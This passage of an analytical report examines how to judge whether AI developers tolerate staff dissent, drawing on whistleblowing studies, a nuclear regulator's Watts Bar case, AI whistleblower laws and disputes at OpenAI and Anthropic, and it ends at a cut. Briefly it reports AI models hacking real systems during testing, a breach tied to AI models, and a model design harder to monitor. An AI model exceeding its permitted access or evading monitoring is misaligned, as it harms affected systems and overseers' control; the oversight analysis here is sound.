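A lab that discloses an incident that did little harm deserves some credit, as a hospital does for recording a near miss. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A developer that has disclosed nothing similar may have had no such incidents, may not have searched its logs, or may have found some and kept them private. To tell which, an outsider would need to search the logs independently and ask staff what they had already reported.

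## What whistleblowing reveals about an organisation

An employee who is worried about a safety decision can say nothing, tell a manager, use a formal channel such as a hotline, go to a regulator or the press, or leave. Her choice depends on how serious the danger seems and on the whistleblowing climate (what staff expect to happen to them and to their concern if they report it). The choices staff make across a company are therefore evidence of how far it tolerates dissent.

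Most whistleblowers seem to raise the problem inside their organisation first. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal from AIWI, the non-profit that also designed the survey of AI staff, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays for information that leads to successful enforcement. Three-quarters of the people it paid had first tried to deal with the problem internally. Their information proved correct, so they may have been more persistent than most. But if AI staff behave in the same way, a developer will often have a chance to respond before any outsider hears of a danger.

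### What people say they would do

In *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing*, Kaptein (2009; journal version 2011) studied how the ethical culture of a workplace affects the way employees respond to wrongdoing. About 5,060 American employees of organisations with at least 200 staff rated how inclined they were to respond in each of five ways: doing nothing, confronting the wrongdoer, telling a manager, calling an ethics hotline and notifying someone outside. They could favour more than one. About 81% were inclined to tell a manager, 52% to confront the wrongdoer and 44% to call the hotline. Kaptein did not ask about resigning.

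The employees also rated eight features of their workplace culture, six of which are in the table. Each number is the change in an intention, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the feature when the other features stay the same ("n.s." means not statistically significant).

| Feature of the culture | Do nothing | Tell a manager | Call the hotline | Go outside |
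|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoers face punishment and the organisation learns | −0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| Staff can discuss ethical problems | −0.07 | 0.18 | n.s. | −0.06 |
| Expectations are clear | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Immediate managers set a good example | n.s. | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Senior managers set a good example | n.s. | n.s. | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Others in the organisation can see wrongdoing | 0.15 | −0.07 | n.s. | 0.11 |

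The first row has the largest effects. Being free to discuss a problem mattered, but expecting the organisation to act on it mattered more, as Reason's account would suggest. Staff whose immediate managers set a good example were also less inclined to use the hotline. Low use of the hotline can therefore be a good sign, provided staff are taking their problems to a manager instead.

The result in the last row, which seems to count against openness, depends on the statistical model. Taken alone, visible wrongdoing went with less inaction (a correlation of −0.17) and less external whistleblowing (−0.13). The signs reverse only after Kaptein controls for the other features. Kaptein's explanation for the reversed result is that people see no need to report what everybody already knows. However, one of the other features has a correlation of 0.77 with visibility, and it is hard to separate the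 effects of features that overlap so much.

Culture accounted for 23% of the variation in willingness to tell a manager, but only 6% in willingness to report outside the company, so a single leak is weak evidence about a company's culture. People who were more inclined to do nothing were also more inclined to report outside (a correlation of 0.34). Some of them may tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. But the correlation also fits a workplace where staff distrust every internal route, stay quiet for years and call a journalist when something seems serious enough.

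Employees report misconduct less often than they say they would. Keating's *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* cites a 2024 report based on two million survey responses, in which 93% of employees said they were inclined to report misconduct but only 50% had reported it when they saw it.

### Busy hotlines and quiet ones

Records of real reports avoid this problem. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 companies listed in the United States. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of hotline systems. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, and workplace safety only 8.1%.

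Stubben and Welch asked whether a high number of internal reports meant that a company had more problems or was catching them earlier. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In an earlier draft, which the researchers summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a rise of one standard deviation in use of the internal reporting system went with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%.

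These effects are modest, and companies that used their systems more were also older and more profitable and, in a subsample of large companies, had stronger governance. Good management could therefore explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. Fewer lawsuits also does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. The study is stronger evidence against treating a rise in reports as bad news than for the claim that hotlines prevent harm.

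Some executives treat whistleblowing reports as bad news. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* says compliance officers told the researchers that many leadership teams had a "goal" of receiving no reports. It points out that a company can reach that goal simply by not telling employees about the hotline.

### How a nuclear regulator looks for fear

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has one of the most developed methods for finding out why employees raise few concerns. It expects every plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". According to the NRC inspection report *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016), this means that the plant encourages employees to raise safety concerns, and they can do so with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. Managers promptly review each concern, prioritise it correctly, resolve it and tell the person who raised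 it what happened.

That covers nearly all of tolerance of dissent, although the feedback need not include reasons. The opposite is a "chilled" work environment, in which employees perceive that somebody is suppressing or discouraging concerns. Because this definition depends on employees' perceptions, the NRC can act without proving that anyone retaliated.

Workers and others can send allegations directly to the NRC, which publishes the number for each plant. Its inspectors also review the plant's own surveys and records, and hold interviews and focus groups. They ask whether people are willing to raise concerns, whether the plant's main system for logging and fixing problems and any alternative channel work, and whether managers prevent retaliation. Each focus group contains people from one department and one level of the hierarchy, so nobody has to answer in front of their manager.

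If the evidence is strong enough, the NRC can send the plant's owner a chilling effect letter. According to an NRC statement reposted by Kearney (2016), the letter is meant to ensure that the owner encourages workers to raise concerns and that managers deal with them. The letter is public, and the NRC can send it before fear has contributed to an accident.

### Watts Bar

Watts Bar is a nuclear plant in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. In January 2016, someone used a hotline to report a hostile environment in the operations department, which runs the reactors, to TVA's inspector general. The inspector general investigated and passed information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017).

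The NRC sent TVA a chilling effect letter on 23 March. It announced that some operations employees might not have felt free to raise concerns, and that people outside the control room might have unduly influenced some licensed operators (NRC, 2016). NewsChannel 5's *NRC Flags TVA Plant's 'Chilled' Work Environment* reported that the NRC had found no serious safety problem but gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan.

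Six months later, inspectors spoke to 136 employees in 17 focus groups and 22 interviews. Conditions in operations had improved a little, but the inspectors now found weaknesses across the plant. Nearly all employees said they personally would raise a nuclear safety concern. Yet nearly half thought retaliation was possible, and most did not believe the plant reviewed concerns promptly or resolved them properly.

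Watts Bar would have scored very well on a survey that asked only whether people would report a nuclear safety concern. The inspectors noticed that employees used the term "nuclear safety" very narrowly. Many were unwilling to raise other matters, and their examples included faulty procedures, long-standing equipment problems, and work orders closed before the work was finished. An employee could keep quiet about any of these and still truthfully say that she would always report a nuclear safety concern.

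Most people felt able to talk to their immediate supervisor but were wary of anyone higher. Some believed that supervisors who regularly passed concerns upwards were ridiculed and got worse appraisals. The concern then reached somebody sympathetic who could do little about it.

Several groups told the inspectors that the real test would be the next planned outage, when the plant shuts down for maintenance and everybody is under pressure to finish on time. In effect, the staff were proposing a test of how fragile the plant's safety culture was. They had little faith in the plant's own surveys. They did not regard them as anonymous because they confused them with other surveys that asked for their work unit, age range and gender.

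In 2016 the NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar, more than about any other plant in the country. Sequoyah, also a TVA plant, was next with 18, and no plant outside TVA had more than 12. Watts Bar's allegations came in at about two a month until the end of August and four a month after that, when TVA had already taken many corrective steps. The inspector general saw this increase as a cause for concern, but it may instead have happened because the letter and the inspection had shown employees that the NRC was listening. The doubts employees expressed in interviews support the inspector general's view, though the count alone could not have settled the matter.

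TVA acknowledged that the work environment had been inconsistent with its values, but the inspector general recorded that management had wrongly described the problem as limited to operations and had resisted outside criticism. In March 2017 the NRC found that TVA had failed to carry out requirements of a 2009 order meant to protect people who raised concerns, and had given the NRC inaccurate information. After mediation that June, the NRC issued a new order requiring extensive corrective actions. The NRC was still reviewing progress at a public meeting in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

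So even a regulator with inspectors, focus groups and legal powers took more than two years to change one plant. Its powers were also limited, because a plant can be a bad place to object without breaking a rule. In October 2016 the NRC told TVA that Watts Bar did not meet the agency's expectations for a safety conscious work environment, but its inspectors had found no violation of more than minor significance.

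### Danger that breaks no law

AI developers have no regulator with an equivalent procedure, so their staff depend more on laws that protect individual whistleblowers. Most of these laws protect people who report something illegal. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, identifies section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. The section forbids employers from retaliating against anyone who reports a violation of a law or regulation to the government or inside the company.

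A company might release a model even though safety tests show that it will give someone excellent help with making a biological weapon. According to LawAI, section 1102.5 would protect an employee who warned the government about this only if the release broke some law. Employees of AI companies complained about this gap in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Confidentiality agreements add to the problem, because the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even when a court would probably refuse to enforce the contract.

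California addressed part of the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk", and may not retaliate against employees who do. Such a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

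Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. They must update the person who reported each month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These requirements are a real advance in getting concerns heard, but they do less to secure a reasoned answer, because a company can describe its investigation every month without explaining its decision.

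The act is narrow in other ways. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else may not qualify. The catastrophe must also happen in one of a few ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a human attacker might not count. LawAI raised a similar objection to an early version of the bill, using the example of a model that gives terrorists very good advice on conventional explosives. The final text does not seem to cover that case either.

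SB 53 may help other employees indirectly, because it turns some broken promises into violations. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that breaking the framework can lead to a fine of up to $1 million, though it is unclear what counts as breaking it. Section 1102.5 protects employees in any job who report violations, so it should now protect an engineer who reports a breach of the framework.

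How much that is worth depends on how precise the framework is. An engineer can report a violation if the company promised fourteen days of testing and stopped after four, but if it promised only "appropriate" testing, she just has a difference of opinion with her manager. A developer that makes vaguer promises therefore gives its staff less that they can safely report.

### Europe and the federal bill

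Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It requires every organisation with at least 50 staff to have an internal reporting channel, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. The organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive defines feedback as information about what action is planned or has been taken, and why, which comes closer to requiring a reasoned answer than anything in American law. Employees can also go straight to the authorities and, in limited circumstances, to the public.

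The directive covers breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger could be a breach. The national laws of EU countries provide the protection against retaliation. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but probably could not rely on a European court if she lost her job.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators of both parties introduced in 2025, would go further in protecting people who report dangers. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would cover reports of a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover reports of security flaws that might let someone steal a model, and no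 contract could waive its protections. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| | Who has protection | What they can report | What the company owes them in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | Violations of law | Nothing |
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Violations of the act, or specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Monthly updates, at large developers |
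| EU directive with the AI Act | Current and former workers, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | Feedback with grounds, within three months |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers, and security flaws | Nothing |

### The case for narrow protection

Critics of broad whistleblower protection worry most that it would expose secrets. LawAI accepts that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's methods by hiring someone who knew them. An employee who published details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. These risks are good reasons to treat disclosures to a newspaper differently from disclosures to a government office, but much weaker reasons to punish someone for reporting confidentially to an official.

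Since 2016, American law has given employees immunity from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover reports of lawful dangers, so an employee who makes one may have to leave out the technical details that would make the warning convincing.

The other objection to internal channels is cost. Stubben and Welch mention employers' fears that underperforming employees will file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection before they lose their jobs, and that written records of complaints will end up in court. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, advises them to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because one legitimate concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can create legal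 risk. Investigating such complaints takes time and money. But the guide also recommends telling whistleblowers, where appropriate, about the costs and risks behind a decision. So even lawyers for employers suggest giving a reasoned answer, because it is in the company's interest.

Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill strikes a sensible balance, but they acknowledge that it probably would not protect reports about highly speculative harms or any disclosure to the media. People with an early, uncertain worry about something new would therefore have the least protection. Detert and Edmondson found that these people already tend to believe they should not speak without solid data.

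### What developers promise

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. When AIWI began its campaign at the end of July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six developers it followed that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it had done so under public pressure over its 2024 exit agreements. AIWI asked all six to publish their policies, including who is covered, how the company investigates and how it protects people. As a second level of openness, it asked them to publish results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how far staff trust the system.

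AIWI's conversations with insiders suggest why the second level matters. One insider knew little about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected using an official channel to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". These are a few people who chose to talk to a campaign group, so their accounts cannot establish how common such feelings are.

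Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, one of which was "speak-up culture". The table gives the five highest scores.

| Company | Speak-up score | What the framework contained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports of noncompliance, protection from retaliation, a route to the board, and no contracts that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly |
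| G42 | 90% | Anonymous reports and a promise to address them promptly |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who report imminent threats to the government |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation |

The other seven companies scored 10% or less. The study's text gives the number as eight, which is inconsistent with OpenAI's score of 25%. SaferAI, where most of the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company. The study scored a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

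AIWI and Stelling's team looked at different documents and got nearly opposite results. OpenAI was the only developer to satisfy AIWI's basic request, yet it has the lowest score in the table. Anthropic shares the highest score but, like xAI, had not published its policy when AIWI's campaign began. Anyone who relied on either measure alone could easily be wrong about which company had promised its staff more.

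Neither measures the whistleblowing climate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the safety document that its framework had promised. They also scored whether a process existed rather than how good it was.

Watts Bar shows how far an organisation's formal arrangements can differ from its climate. In 2016 it had a system for logging problems, a separate programme for employees' concerns, surveys, a panel to monitor safety culture and an order from its regulator about retaliation. Judged on those arrangements alone, it would have outscored every company in the table. Yet nearly half of the employees inspectors consulted thought they might suffer for raising a concern.

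The promises are also limited in scope. Anthropic's channel, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, was for reporting noncompliance with the company's own policy, so an employee who thought the policy itself was too weak would have had nothing to report. The newer version of the framework dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. The company explained its reasons at length, but employees can no longer report it for breaking that commitment.

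### Reading the reports together

If developers published their results, an outsider would need to read several figures together, three of which help to interpret the number of reports.

The anonymous share is the proportion of people who report without giving their name. Keating puts it at about 52% in the United States, using NAVEX's 2025 figures, and treats a rise as a sign of fear. But the share can also rise because more people are reporting. Suppose 60 people a year report under their own names, and the company then opens an anonymous channel that attracts 40 people who would otherwise have kept quiet. The anonymous share rises from zero to 40%, although nobody has become more afraid. It would be more worrying if the total stayed at 60 and 40 of those people stopped giving their names.

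The substantiation rate is the share of reports that an investigation confirms. A low rate may mean that staff make unfounded complaints, that investigators are not thorough, or that many reports are anonymous and so harder to follow up. A very high rate is not necessarily good, because frightened staff may make fewer unfounded reports but also fewer valid ones, as in the ten-person example.

The most direct evidence of whether an organisation tolerates dissent is what happens to people after they report a problem. If 12 of 40 employees who report under their own names leave within a year, compared with 4 of 40 similar colleagues who reported nothing, the company needs to explain the difference. Some of the 12 may have been unhappy before they reported, so an outsider should interview them. Reporters' pay, projects and promotions matter as much as departures.

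The table combines internal and external reports with problems that somebody found independently, for example by searching logs. "Many" and "few" are relative to similar companies of the same size.

| Internal reports | External reports | Problems found independently | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Few | Staff trust the channel and managers fix what they report | Whether the reports include serious matters, and the substantiation rate |
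| Many | Few | Many | Managers do not act on reports, or staff miss what the search finds | Whether staff had already reported the same problems |
| Many | Many | Few or many | Staff speak up inside but get no satisfactory answer | The share of reports that received reasons, and whether publicity raised both counts |
| Few | Many | Few or many | Staff distrust the internal channel | What happened to earlier internal reporters, and the anonymous share |
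| Few | Few | Many | Staff are afraid, or do not notice problems | Confidential interviews about what they noticed |
| Few | Few | Few, after a thorough search | The company is probably safe | Whether the searchers share the staff's blind spots |
| Few | Few | Nobody has looked | Safety or fear | Everything |

The formal count will understate how often staff speak up at companies where people settle most problems by talking to their managers. An outsider who finds few internal reports should therefore ask about informal ones before concluding that staff are silent. External reports are rare enough that two or three employees with a shared grievance could move a small company from one row to another.

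From 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state attorney general to publish a yearly report with anonymised totals of covered employees' disclosures. The totals will combine companies, so they will not show which developer's staff went to the state or whether those employees had tried to tell a manager first.

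## What the public record at AI companies shows

Outsiders cannot judge a particular company from combined totals, so they still rely on resignations, dismissals, open letters and press reports. Most of this evidence comes from people who are defending one side. The fullest record concerns OpenAI, where several disputes have become public since 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and what followed

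In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit because he no longer trusted the leadership to handle advanced AI responsibly, did not sign. Nobody disputes that the agreements existed, but there is disagreement about who knew of the threat to people's equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about it and was embarrassed by it, and the company promised not to carry it out.

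The clauses concern the second part of tolerance, freedom from penalty, but only for people who had left. An employee could have argued with her manager for years and received careful answers, then learned of the clause only when she left.

Jan Leike resigned in the same month. He had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had access to the people who set the company's priorities and had disagreed with them for some time, but he did not say they had punished him for it. His complaint was about OpenAI's safety ethos, so it is weak evidence about whether the company tolerated dissent.

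The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 concerned tolerance of dissent. Eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk, and that some of them feared retaliation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for offering few details. The agreements would have made details hard to provide, but without details outsiders could not tell whether the concerns were serious.

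By the time the letter appeared, OpenAI had released former staff from their promise never to criticise it. It later published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, which had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, said it would not enforce them. These changes removed a financial penalty for speaking out after leaving, but did not require managers to answer objections.

Complaints about publishing research continued. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish work on the risks of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left that October, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers another departure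 and reports that insiders anonymously told WIRED they thought OpenAI had grown more cautious about work on the economic harms of AI. OpenAI replied that its economic research covers possible disruption as well as benefits.

A company can restrict what its researchers publish and still listen to them in private. The restriction matters more when the research is itself an objection to the company's plans, for example if an economist found that a planned product was likely to put many people out of work. None of these accounts shows how often that happened, or whether the researchers got an answer inside the company.

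### A warning that executives answered

In October 2026 twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), their letter cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

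If that is accurate, the two employees had permission to speak, reached people with authority and received a reason. Those are three of the four parts of tolerance, and whether the fourth was in place depends on what happened to the employees afterwards. The failure was in the safety ethos, because executives heard a warning about a real weakness and put the schedule first. An organisation with a weak safety ethos and high tolerance of dissent would behave this way.

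The account went from the employees to the newspaper to the lawmakers, and the executives' full reply may have been more thoughtful than one sentence suggests. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar, on 31 August. OpenAI may have been trying to hide the warnings, or it may have answered only what Casar asked. Either way, readers could not have learned from OpenAI's own chronology of the breach that anyone had argued for better monitoring beforehand.

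### Dissent that leaders endorse

The breach also prompted employees to speak out much more publicly. In July 2026 over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. Some executives have called for a slowdown too, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

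So many signatures are good evidence that employees had permission to speak. They are weaker evidence of what happens to people who displease their managers, because an employee takes little risk by signing something her chief executive agrees with. The first person to sign might have taken a real risk, since she could not know how the leadership would react. Joining was easy once several hundred colleagues had signed, as the threshold model predicts.

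Leaders who sincerely want every company to slow down together may still refuse to postpone their own launch by ten days while competitors carry on. A stricter test of tolerance of dissent would be whether an employee who asked OpenAI to delay a specific model, even if no other company did the same, got either the delay or an explanation for the refusal.

Once a company's leaders have endorsed a slowdown, the unwelcome dissenter may be someone who opposes it. Suppose an engineer thinks that pausing would let a more careless developer take the lead. If her colleagues treat her as a traitor, the company has a problem with dissent, even though its staff have just criticised the whole industry in public.

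### The Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added OpenAI's denial and admitted it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story, but OpenAI said the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety.

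Both sides describe senior people who are each responsible for a different kind of risk. They disagree over whether to call this arrangement a team, which is a narrower dispute than the headlines suggest. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and nobody has alleged that OpenAI reorganised the work to punish critics.

The change bears on the third part of tolerance because it affects where a warning goes. The Next Web argued that no single team now saw the whole picture or was clearly responsible for saying that a model was too dangerous. It also gave the opposing argument, that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists working beside the engineers may notice more and act sooner.

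We cannot tell from the organisation chart who is right. The Navy's submarine safety offices work because they can stop a certification, and NASA's failed partly because they depended on the programmes they were checking. It would help to know whether Jain or one of the three leaders at OpenAI can hold back a launch without the agreement of somebody responsible for revenue. Early in August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed a model whose hacking ability had reached a threshold the company called critical, so somebody still had that power, though OpenAI did not say who.

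*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety in July, while OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. The reorganisation may have made objecting harder for a while, because an engineer who had won Heidecke's trust would have had to start again with someone else.

### A resignation from Anthropic

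Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that the leading labs were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build ever more powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The Hugging Face breach, which involved a competitor's models, contributed to his decision to resign.

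Coxon's resignation shows that an Anthropic researcher had a strong objection and felt able to state it publicly as he left. Whether Anthropic tolerates dissent depends on what happened before he left. He may have told his managers that the company should stop racing, heard a detailed defence of its strategy, and rejected it. He may have raised the objection and received no answer, or never raised it because he thought the strategy was not open to discussion. Outsiders would see the same resignation and the same warning in each case.

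Coxon's departure combined what Hirschman calls exit and voice. His objection failed at least in the sense that Anthropic did not change course enough to keep him. That alone does not show intolerance of dissent, because he objected to competition between several companies, and no answer from a manager at one of them could have resolved that objection.

Employees who stay after criticising their company are better evidence of its tolerance of dissent than those who leave. Other AI employees were making similar statements at about the same time as Coxon, and outsiders began to speculate about why staff at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke so freely. An employee who publicly agrees with a departing critic and stays in her job puts her own position at risk, which Coxon no longer did. If her projects, pay and access to meetings are unchanged a year later, Anthropic will have shown that it did not penalise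 dissent in at least one hard case, but it would still have to show that it had considered what she said.

OpenAI dismissed one of those outspoken employees, Tomek Korbak, within three weeks after he wrote on 11 September, "I’m quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does." He had added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. They gave their accounts in social media posts and in a joint letter, published on 8 October, to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI.

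| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
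| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and coined the term "pacing" | She had accessed an executive's email | She had permission, for recruiting. IT did not remove the access when she asked, and she reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident |
| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment, took part in the Hugging Face investigation and sought agreement between companies to keep models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared company secrets, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents |

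Balesni believed the real reason was "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Wang thought the message to those who remained was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that after they published their letter, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also praised the researchers' willingness to speak up and challenge ideas. In an internal memo from the day before the letter,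 which OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader made the same denial and "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

OpenAI's accounts of METR's part in the dismissals are hard to reconcile. On 1 October, The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Eight days later, Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the mishandling. These statements could all be true if the three researchers broke several rules, only some of which involved METR. METR declined to comment.

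According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, which had investigated the breach alongside METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) described a suspected leak of model designs, which the three denied. People might turn on disappearing messages to hide a leak, or just because they dislike leaving sensitive conversations on a phone. The setting may also have deleted the evidence that would show which was true in this case.

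The researchers denied two further leaks. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. The three wrote that they did not know the source, and that the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree limits on such designs. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board. They said OpenAI had never raised that allegation with them, so they had had no chance to answer it.

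Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI what the three dismissed safety researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026. The closest OpenAI came to explaining the dismissals, in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), was that its work requires "a high degree of trust".

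### Retaliation, enforcement or a moving line

The public record is consistent with three explanations. OpenAI may have wanted to remove inconvenient critics and looked for a pretext. It may have found serious leaks and dismissed the people responsible, who happened to be outspoken. Or it may have tightened its rules on outside contacts and applied the stricter rules to conduct that managers had previously accepted.

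The researchers' letter gives some support to the last of these. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". If so, Korbak could have done what he honestly thought his job required while a security team honestly thought he had broken the rules. An investigator could sensibly apply British Airways' standard for its flight crews, which is whether a reasonably prudent employee with the same training might have acted in the same way. The investigator would need the written policies in force at the time, any instructions from managers and any of the messages that survive.

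It would help even more to know how OpenAI treats people who break the same rules without criticising the company. Retaliation would be a much more likely explanation if engineers who haven't complained also use disappearing messages with outside contacts and keep their jobs, and a less likely one if OpenAI has dismissed several of them.

OpenAI could have decent reasons for saying so little. Describing a leak could reveal what leaked, and publicly describing a former employee's misconduct could harm them or lead to a lawsuit. But OpenAI could still give its evidence to the researchers, who say they never received it, or to an independent investigator.

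Of the four parts of tolerance, permission has fairly strong support. All three had criticised the race to build advanced AI on social media, and Korbak had explicitly praised his freedom to do so. Balesni wrote that he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, so he at least had a hearing. The unnamed leader's memo agreed with the researchers' recommendations, but agreeing in general terms is easier than giving a reason for a particular decision. The dispute is about freedom from penalty, and OpenAI has kept private the facts that would settle it.

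One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, has not come true. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, including Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to start. A company trying to avoid outside scrutiny would have been unlikely to do that. However, Altman had promised such access before the dismissals, and going back on it afterwards would have seemed to confirm the accusation. OpenAI can also value outside assessors while keeping much tighter control over which employees talk to them.

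### Whether colleagues fell silent

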